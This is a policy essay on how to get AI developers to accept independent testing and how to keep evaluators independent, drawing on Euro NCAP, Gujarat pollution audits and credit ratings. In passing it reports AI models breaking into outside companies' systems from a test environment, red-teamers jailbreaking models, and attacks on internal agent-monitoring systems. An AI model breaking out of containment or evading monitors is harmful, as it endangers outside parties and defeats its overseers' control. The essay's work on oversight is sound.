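Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests cars and gives them star ratings, has used this approach since 1997. Its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) lets a carmaker, a member organisation or a third party nominate any unrated model on sale in its area, however few the maker expects to sell. Whoever nominates the model pays for the test.

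If the model is already on sale, the programme generally buys the cars anonymously from dealers. According to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*, the maker learns which cars the programme has bought only once they reach the laboratory.

Carmakers still hold technical data that the testers need. If a carmaker withholds data in a test that a member is paying for, the car gets no score for that part of the assessment. If the carmaker is paying, testing can't start until it supplies the data. But it can't delay the test indefinitely, because a member may take over once a model has been on the road for six months without a rating.

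Cooperation has advantages too. A maker that works with Euro NCAP can have a rating ready when a car launches. If a test reveals an unexpected problem, the maker can limit the damage by paying for a retest, provided it fixes the cars it has already sold as well as new ones. But if a maker's test car turns out to contain prototype parts, Euro NCAP won't select test cars for the maker's next two models until at least a month after customers start receiving theirs.

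Carmakers were "very hostile" to the programme at first but later used their stars in advertising, according to the European Commission. In the first round, the Rover 100 got one star out of four, and What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that it went off sale soon afterwards because the result put off so many buyers. Leading carmakers protested that no car could get four stars. Five months later the Volvo S40 got four, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*.

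Euro NCAP reports in *Car safety testing* that about 90% of new cars sold now have a valid rating, so a buyer can notice when a car has none. An "unrated" label doesn't prove that the maker refused a test, though, because Euro NCAP can't test every model.

Publicity did much less for people outside the car. In an undated account written after Euro NCAP's tenth anniversary, the Commission called the industry's response on pedestrian protection "very poor". Only one car had ever earned four stars for it, fewer than 7% had earned three, and the Commission expected improvement only once new legislation took effect. This is probably because buyers pay to protect themselves and their passengers, while pedestrians have no say in the purchase. The same problem could arise with AI. Customers will notice if a model writes bad code, but if the model is used in a cyberattack, the victim is usually someone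 else. Market pressure may therefore get developers to accept tests of quality but not tests for catastrophic risks.

### What outsiders can't buy

Euro NCAP can test a car before launch only if the maker lets it choose from early production. If the maker refuses, Euro NCAP can wait and buy the car after launch, since most models stay on sale for years. AI evaluators may not have that long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.2, in November, so a six-month deadline would have fallen after the newer model's release. If a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot buy access to test it.

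A customer account also comes with the developer's safeguards, which can hide what the underlying model can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared a new Chinese model with the strongest American ones. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the American models completed 28.5. The two institutes tested the closed American models with their safeguards turned off, which the public can't do. An evaluator with an ordinary account might have met refusals and underestimated what someone could do with a stolen copy of one of those models.

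### Protecting the testers

Testing without permission also depends on testers not being punished for it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. The terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini prohibited jailbreaking, even to look for threats to national security. A researcher who jailbroke a model anyway could lose her account or face legal action.

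The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* sets out two promises a developer could make to researchers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. The developer would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and not to close their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Researchers need both, because a developer that has only promised not to sue can still cut off their access halfway through a study.

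Some legal protection for researchers has started to appear. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reported on a standard set of authorisations and protections that companies can choose to adopt. But a developer that wants to block testing is unlikely to adopt it, so researchers may lack protection where they need it most.

A law could cover every developer, but the United States doesn't yet have one that clearly protects researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Copyright Office believes the ban on bypassing digital locks doesn't apply to some common ways of testing AI. The office did not grant an exemption, however, and researchers who use other methods may still be liable under that ban or under anti-hacking laws.

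These protections raise q in the decision rule by allowing more people to test. *FLARE-AI* (2026) argues that independent researchers can test more broadly than in-house or contracted testers and respond faster to new problems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds that some flaws, including jailbreaks, carry over from one company's models to another's. Testing a cooperative developer's models may therefore reveal flaws in those of a rival that refused.

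### Naming companies that decline

Customers can't draw conclusions from a refusal they never hear about, so an evaluator could publish the names of developers that decline a test.

The closest existing practice is to grade companies whether or not they cooperate. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded companies using public documents and survey answers from those that took part. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the grades are expert opinions rather than audit results. The best grade was a C+, the same as in December 2025, so publicity hadn't visibly raised the top grade in that time.

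A list that only names the companies that declined a test can also mislead. When Kelly reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold models from the UK institute, the White House had asked them to do so. A fair list would state which test each company declined, the terms it was offered and its reason for declining.

Publicly naming companies that withdraw from a test may discourage some from joining. METR let developers leave its early-2026 exercise without disclosing that they had left, which may have helped persuade four of them to join. Evaluators that depend on developers for access have a reason to keep refusals quiet, so a government or a consumer group is better placed to publish them.

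### Buyers and insurers

A large customer can require an independent test before buying a model, so that a developer that refuses the test loses the contract. The leader in the earlier example loses 4 on average by taking a test it has an even chance of winning, so the lost business would have to bring its total cost of refusal above 4 for testing to be the better choice.

Customers can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere when a developer refuses a test only if they have an acceptable alternative. The shrinking gaps between top models in public rankings should make this threat easier to carry out. But most buyers will ask for tests of the risks they face themselves, which leaves risks to other people unaddressed. A government is an exception, because it buys AI and also has to deal with harm to the public.

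Insurers could charge untested developers more, or refuse to cover them. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) supports compulsory verification and points out that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. Insurers need test results to set prices, so they are more likely to reinforce testing than to start it. A catastrophe could also cost more than a developer owns, and a company has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay.

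### Do companies act on the results?

Getting a developer to accept a test achieves little if the developer then ignores the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a 2026 Belfer Center study by Casper, Singh and colleagues, looked for public evidence of how companies responded to such findings. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

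The researchers extracted 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. They classed 179 as significant risks, then checked whether the developer had publicly credited the finding and described a specific, proportionate remedy, such as a new safeguard. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no such response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

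The 14% is best read as the minimum share of risks that companies addressed, because a developer that fixed a flaw without saying why would count as not responding. Brundage and colleagues credit government institutes with finding problems that developers did fix. Still, outsiders can't check fixes that nobody has described.

Casper and colleagues suggest formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those used in food, drugs and transport. These would make tests more useful, but failing one would also have more serious consequences, so a developer would need a stronger reason to agree to be tested.

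### When a legal duty should apply

A law can require the test, but it has to define who it covers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists that definition among the early choices California faces in implementing its frontier AI law.

Lawmakers could decide which models need testing based on the computing power used in training, which a developer can estimate beforehand. But with better training methods, a smaller run can produce an equally dangerous model. Company size is easy to check but is a poor guide to what a model can do. Measured capability is closest to the actual risk, but measuring it already requires a test. A cheap screening test could identify which models need the full one.

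The law must also say when to test again. Illinois requires large developers to have their compliance audited every year (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues report that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. A yearly schedule could miss several such updates, so the law might also require a test after any major change.

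The stage of testing determines which harms it can prevent.

| Stage | What a test could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training ends | Further training of a model that already behaves dangerously | The model may gain new abilities later |
| Before internal use | Harm from the developer's own use of the model | Outsiders may not know when internal use begins |
| Before release | Misuse by customers, and failures of the final safeguards | Harm inside the company may already have happened |

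Testing can itself be dangerous. Freedman and Hadfield describe how Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody noticed at the time. A duty to test before internal use wouldn't have prevented this unless it also set rules for containing the model during the test.

Testing before release can happen too early to cover the final version or too late to be thorough. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute couldn't verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that OpenAI had no obligation to follow its advice. A useful duty would require developers to give testers the version that customers will get and enough time to examine it.

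### How large a penalty must be

Let F be the penalty for refusing, and d the chance that a regulator detects the refusal and collects it. The developer does better to take the test if

dF > (1 − p)l − pg − r

The right-hand side is the developer's expected loss from the test, minus what it already loses by refusing. The table shows the penalty needed when g is 2, r is 1 and the regulator collects it a quarter of the time.

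| Developer's chance of passing | Penalty needed if failing costs 10 | Penalty needed if failing costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | 12 | 52 |
| 0% | 36 | 116 |

The developers most likely to fail a test are the ones a regulator most wants to test, and it takes the largest penalty to deter them from refusing. A fixed fine can easily be too small. If failing would delay a launch by four weeks, and each week of delay costs the developer $50 million, a developer sure of failing would rather pay any fine below $200 million than take the test, even if the regulator always collected the fine.

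Under a ban on releasing untested models, nobody has to guess these amounts. The regulator can see a release, and a developer that refuses the test loses the launch it was trying to protect. The ban doesn't address internal use, where violations are much harder to detect. Developers also have to believe that the government will enforce it. Boxing's sanctioning bodies have often excused their stars from compulsory fights, and a government that depends on a leading developer's models might be just as lenient.

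Penalizing developers for refusing a bad test does not make the test informative. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. An unreliable compulsory test delays useful products when it fails safe models, and gives developers an official endorsement when it passes dangerous ones.

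### Would compulsory tests protect the leaders?

Critics of compulsory testing can object that it burdens small companies most. A $2 million test would cost 20% of yearly revenue for a company with revenue of $10 million, but only 0.02% for one with $10 billion. A leading developer might support the requirement because it keeps smaller competitors out.

OpenAI's support for compulsory audits invites this suspicion. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. But OpenAI might have other motives. A rule that also applies to its rivals would remove the disadvantage of being the only company to publish a bad result. The bill's sponsors also want one national standard to replace differing state rules, which would suit any company that operates nationwide.

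The bill tries to spare small companies by setting requirements according to a developer's size. One of its sponsors says it focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). If so, the objection is much weaker, since most entrants would be exempt from the heaviest duties.

Exempting smaller developers is risky, because a company doesn't have to lead the field to build a dangerous model. Kimi K3 was well behind the American models, yet it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. A capability threshold would cover such a model regardless of its developer's size.

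Public money could then pay for tests that a small developer can't afford. In the earlier example, a challenger that pays the testing cost of 6 itself needs a 58% chance of success to take part, but only an 8% chance if someone else pays. A challenger with a good model may welcome the test, since it has no reputation to rely on.

Funding individual tests won't be enough if there are too few testers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 documents that developers published about their models. Developers had run 68% of the evaluations internally, and the same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly. If a law suddenily required many more outside tests, small developers could have to delay their launches while they waited behind the leading developers for an evaluator.

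## Who chooses and pays the tester

California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Under such a law, a developer could no longer choose whether to be tested. But if it still picks the tester, it can look for one that is likely to pass it.

Harsher penalties make a lenient tester more valuable to a developer. The leader in the earlier examples gains 2 by passing a test and loses 10 by failing. Suppose it has a 50% chance of passing with a strict tester and an 80% chance with a lenient one. Hiring the lenient tester improves its expected result by 3.6. If a new law raises the loss for a failed test to 30, the improvement is 9.6.

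A tester that wants repeat business has a reason to meet this demand. Suppose a lenient report brings it future work worth W. Suppose also that somebody exposes the report with probability b, which costs the tester K in lost clients or a lost licence. Honesty pays only if

bK > W

Suppose a lenient tester gains $1 million in further work from the developer (W) but loses $5 million if exposed (K). If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is $500,000, so the tester does better to be lenient. A regulator could make honesty more profitable by raising the chance of exposure above 20%. It could also stop the developer from rewarding the tester with more work, which would reduce W to zero.

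Evaluator capture occurs when an evaluator's dependence on the companies it evaluates weakens its judgement. A captured evaluator can favour a developer without lying, by choosing easier tests, ending its search for problems sooner or giving the developer the benefit of the doubt.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to prevent capture comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

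The old system had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

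The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this type of audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
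- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The table shows how many readings of particulates (soot and dust) were just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

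| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

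Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. Changing the auditors' incentives was therefore enough to change their reports.

Plants under the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues argue that those high readings were genuine.

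The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the worst polluters made nearly all the cuts. The regulator also treated these plants more harshly. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution where a bad result had serious consequences. AI developers have made no adequate public response to most of the significant risks in the Belfer Center's study, so more honest testers alone might not change developers' behaviour much.

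The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant under the new system got all four. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this change helped. But the researchers didn't randomise it separately, so something else might have changed at the same time.

The four parts probably also depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can pocket higher pay or take a bribe. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when their readings are checked. If the fee doesn't cover the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to skip them.

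About three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, even though audits were a legal duty and the regulator could close plants that didn't file. Some of these plants had shut down or said that the rule didn't apply to them, but others chose to risk the penalty. Under the old system, especially dirty plants seem to have been less likely to file.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and yields $7,300 in benefits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Software now assigns an auditor to each plant without input from auditors or officials, and the plant pays a fixed price.

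### Shopping for a good rating

Companies that want to borrow usually pay an agency to rate how safe their debt is. They can shop for ratings by approaching several agencies and using the most favourable grade.

This biases the ratings that investors see even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each make random errors with a standard deviation of one grade. The best of their three ratings will be about 0.85 of a grade too high on average. A developer that commissions three safety assessments and publishes only the best would benefit in the same way, as Meta could on Arena.

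Shopping also gives agencies a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency, the monitoring team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

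Both results are better evidence of leniency under commercial pressure than of shopping itself, because neither shows a borrower rejecting a harsh agency. Such leniency is a particular concern for AI because there are so few frontier developers. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year and survive losing one. An evaluator with three clients might not survive losing the largest, which is likely to be a leading developer.

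One partial remedy is to make clients pay before they know the result. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required clients to pay upfront. An agency paid this way keeps its fee after a harsh rating, but it can still lose the next contract.

### Licensing private verifiers

Several proposals would have governments license the testers and let them compete. The government would set safety outcomes, and private bodies called independent verification organisations would certify that developers meet them. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI, traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". The policy writer Dean Ball developed a version that he likens to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned his version into model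 legislation.

Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to keep improving their methods. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate organisations.

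The proposals differ in how hard they make it for developers to refuse verification. Certification is voluntary in the plan Fathom describes, but companies that opt in get a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier.

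The institute objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under all these schemes. Gujarat's old system strongly supports this objection, because it was also a licensed market. Auditors certified by the regulator competed for the plants' business, but much of the competition was over who could supply an acceptable report most cheaply.

Defenders could reply that Gujarat's regulator hardly used its powers. It thought the audits too inaccurate to act on, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality. A government that repeated some of the verifiers' tests and revoked licences would make leniency much riskier. Reputation can help too. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to matter more in markets with few auditors. But they also say recent American experience suggests that even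 very concentrated markets need oversight. Licensing therefore seems unlikely to prevent capture unless the government also checks the verifiers' work.

The institute would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to assess the developer accurately. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would put the developers' own money at risk, enforce standards and review incidents.

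Members of a mutual insurer share one another's losses, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. But they might all prefer loose standards that are cheap to meet. Dattani co-founded an AI insurance company, so he has a financial interest in the idea. The larger problem is still that a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay.

### Capture without a false score

An evaluator can become captured without falsifying any results. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, their customers and funders, a regulator and an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores. In one version the evaluator became a business that depended on the developers for revenue. This changed four things:

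- Developers could pay to submit several entries per round, and only the best one counted.
- Developers that paid also got early information about how new benchmarks would be scored.
- Some developers had extra money for submissions from a parent company or partner, and others had none.
- The evaluator collected the submission fees as well as money from funders.

The researchers ran this version 30 times with fixed rules determining the companies' decisions, and twice with language models making them. Market concentration rose slightly on average in the rule-based runs, but the increase could easily have been chance. It fell in both language-model runs. We therefore can't tell from the simulation whether capture would help the largest companies.

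The gap between benchmark scores and how well the models met customers' needs widened by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both language-model runs. One developer also gained about 8 percentage points of market share while spending a smaller part of its budget on safety. It gained because it made good use of the extra submissions, not because its model was safer.

Two runs are far too few to measure any of these effects. The researchers chose the size of the companies' allowances and the value of early access themselves, and removed a reporting delay to make the effect as large as possible. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast. Its evaluator sells leaderboard entries, so it provides little evidence about whether a safety auditor would be lenient with a client. But it illustrates how an evaluator that measures every entry honestly could still favour some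 developers by selling extra attempts and early information.

### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 sets out what would make embedded evaluators credible. Besides separate ownership, editorial control and protection from retaliation, the signatories want:

- several evaluation organisations at each developer, with expertise in different risks and freedom to publish their disagreements
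- openness about methods, findings, access and contract terms, with redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property
- prompt and unfiltered communication with the company's board
- the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed so far meet only some of these conditions. Even a developer that met all of them could choose its evaluators. Protection from retaliation would make it less risky for an evaluator to be harsh during a project, but the developer could invite someone else next time.

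Several evaluators would help with this. If each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a problem, and they miss problems independently, the chance that all three miss it is under 3%, but if they all miss the same problems, it is still 30%.

Critics think the leading evaluators are too much alike. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the Forum's twelve member organisations and their links to the industry. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asks whether the public would trust a safety group with the same ties to oil companies. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some evaluators have faced attacks for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and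 has funded a lot of AI safety work.

The Forum has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, for the conditions under which evaluators work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it. The standard's question about employment covers people who work for the developer during the evaluation, but not those who have just left it or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The assessment disclosed these talks, but the answer to the standard's question was still "No".

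A developer's rivals can also bias an evaluator. AEF-1 bars the tested developer from controlling the evaluator's finances, but only requires disclosure of a competitor's stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If a rival did have influence, it would probably want the evaluator to be too harsh, whereas the usual worry about capture is that the evaluator will be too lenient.

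Shared funding can bias evaluators towards harshness as well. Leicht pointed out in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, that the same donors often supported evaluators and the groups lobbying for more evaluation. He also argued that alarming results about a model's abilities attract attention and can make its developer look advanced. Evaluators might therefore exaggerate what a model can do and still be too lenient about its developer's behavior, and these errors wouldn't cancel out because they concern different questions.

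Some of this overlap has a good reason: few people understand frontier models well, and many of them learned by working at the companies that build them. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone who had worked at them would be more independent but might miss more problems. METR has also published unflattering findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's evidence shows ties that could influence findings, but it doesn't show that an evaluator changed a finding because of them. The ties still matter because the public rarely sees enough of the underlying evidence to check the findings.

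Longer disclosure periods and a ban on job talks during an evaluation would be easy improvements. They would not address testers' hope of future access, which Bak-Coleman also considers a gap in the standard.

### Comparing the arrangements

Governments could let developers choose their testers, license a market of verifiers, assign testers at random from a pool, or do the testing themselves.

| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Cost |
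|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | Weak, because a harsh tester can lose work and access | High if the developer wants a thorough test, since it can pick a specialist who knows its systems | Low for the public, and the developer may save money with a shallow test |
| Licensed market | Weak unless the government checks verifiers' work and revokes licences | Could grow as demand attracts specialists | Developers pay for verification, and the government pays for supervision |
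| Random assignment from a pool | Strong against the lure of repeat business, but not against shared funders or outlook | Only as good as the pool, and a new tester needs time to learn the developer's systems | Higher fees, plus the cost of repeat checks |
| Government tester | Free of developers' fees, but exposed to political pressure | Depends on whether the government can hire and keep specialists | Taxpayers pay unless the government charges developers |

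Random assignment of testers has the strongest evidence behind it, but Gujarat tested it only as part of a package. A government tester isn't obviously better. Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. In AI, the White House asked developers to withhold models from the UK institute, which showed that political considerations can also get in the way of a test.

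A common fund could make random assignment workable without a large new agency. A plan published by Tech Policy Press proposes that such a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, select and pay the assessors instead of leaving this to the companies. The nonprofit would take advice from industry, so it would need rules to stop developers from influencing the assignments.

The arrangement would need some changes for AI. Learning how a frontier developer works can take months, so an evaluator assigned for only a year would spend much of that time learning. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where an auditor has to learn a lot about each client. A term of two or three years would keep most of the arrangement's benefit, as long as the developer couldn't extend it as a reward.

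Developers would want to reject evaluators that work with a rival or have weak security. These are fair reasons, but each rejection gives the developer back some control over who tests it. Suppose one of four evaluators in a pool is lenient. A developer that chooses freely can hire it every time, while random assignment selects it a quarter of the time. If the developer can reject one of the stricter evaluators, that chance rises to a third, and if it can reject two, to a half. Somebody other than the developer should therefore decide whether an objection is valid.

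Repeat checks would be harder to use for AI. A second laboratory can measure the same factory's waste water and compare the numbers, and averaging over many readings shows which auditors are accurate. A second AI evaluator can rerun a benchmark or try to break the same safeguards, but no similar measurement shows whether a company's safety practices are good enough. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so there would be too few audits to rank evaluators fairly or pay them by accuracy. A government institute could still repeat the measurable parts, such as hacking tests, and publish any large differences in the results.

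None of these arrangements guarantees that evaluators examine the right things. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public. An independent tester can still give a misleading pass if the developer decides which version of the model it tests or how long the testing lasts.

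## Fixing the test conditions and publishing the results

If a law lets the developer control the test conditions or the published report, the developer can comply and still reveal very little, no matter how independent the tester is.

### Which version the tester gets

A developer often has several versions of one model, and each answers a different question.

| Version | What a test of it can show |
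|---|---|
| Early snapshot | Dangerous abilities, while the developer can still change its plans |
| Final model without safeguards | What someone could do with a stolen copy, or after getting past the filters |
| Final model with safeguards | Whether the filters hold |
| The product on sale | Whether customers got the model that passed |

If the law requires results for only one version of a model, the developer can pick the version with the most flattering results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that a model looks less dangerous when its developer reports only results with the safeguards on. Under their standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, developers should name the exact version tested and the safeguards that were active.

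The tested version also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them fails. For example, a finding that a filter stops most attacks would lapse when the developer replaces that filter.

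### Access, time and evidence

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to get more access when they are expected to provide more assurance. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest, at which the auditor can mainly describe a particular system, as a baseline for all frontier developers. The companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second level, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

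Suppose a developer says that its monitors check everything AI agents do inside the company. At the lowest level, an auditor might read a description of the monitors and try them out. At the next, it might compare them with the company's own logs and interview the staff who respond to alerts. The auditor would need the highest level to rule out that the company was hiding a group of agents from it.

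Deep access can include the model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. That would help only if the auditor had reason to trust the summaries, and it might not if the developer supplied the system.

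More access doesn't guarantee a more informative result, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two early projects that illustrate this. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its models had done. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That employee had a narrow question and could run experiments to answer it, though reconstructing an incident may also be harder than attacking a monitor.

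Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control.

A regime could partly deal with this by making the developer state a precise claim before the test. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask whether a claim matches what was tested. "Our monitoring is effective" is too vague for that, but a tester could refute a claim that the monitor catches at least 95% of a defined set of attacks.

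The claim also determines how much time the tester needs. If the monitor catches every attack the tester tries, the tester needs 59 attacks to support a catch rate of 95% with the usual 95% confidence, and almost 3,000 to support 99.9%. At half an hour per attack, one person would need about 30 hours to test the first claim and almost nine months of full-time work to test the second. A developer that claims 99.9% and gives its tester a week is asking the public to take most of the claim on trust. The law could therefore tie the minimum testing time to the claim instead of setting the same number of days for every developer.

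The timing of visits matters too, because a company with advance notice can tidy up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists unannounced visits as an option but favors having evaluators there continuously. Evaluators should also get any information they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

### One protocol, and questions nobody has seen

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* warns that the benchmark scores people compare often come from fundamentally different conditions. A common protocol would set the same tools, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rules for every developer.

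Developers can fairly object that a standard set-up understates what some models can do. The tester could run each test twice, once in the standard set-up and once in the developer's preferred one at a similar cost, and publish both scores. Customers could use the standard scores to compare models. When a test measures a dangerous ability, the higher score should count, because a serious attacker would look for the best set-up.

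The protocol also has to keep the questions secret, or developers could train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators want to keep their questions private, just as developers want to keep their models private.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google has tried. The model and the questions run together in a sealed computing environment, where the evaluator can't see the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators were AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They used unreleased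 prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller, cheaper models. Google risked little status by testing such a model, so the pilot is better evidence that the method works than that leading developers will submit their best models to it.

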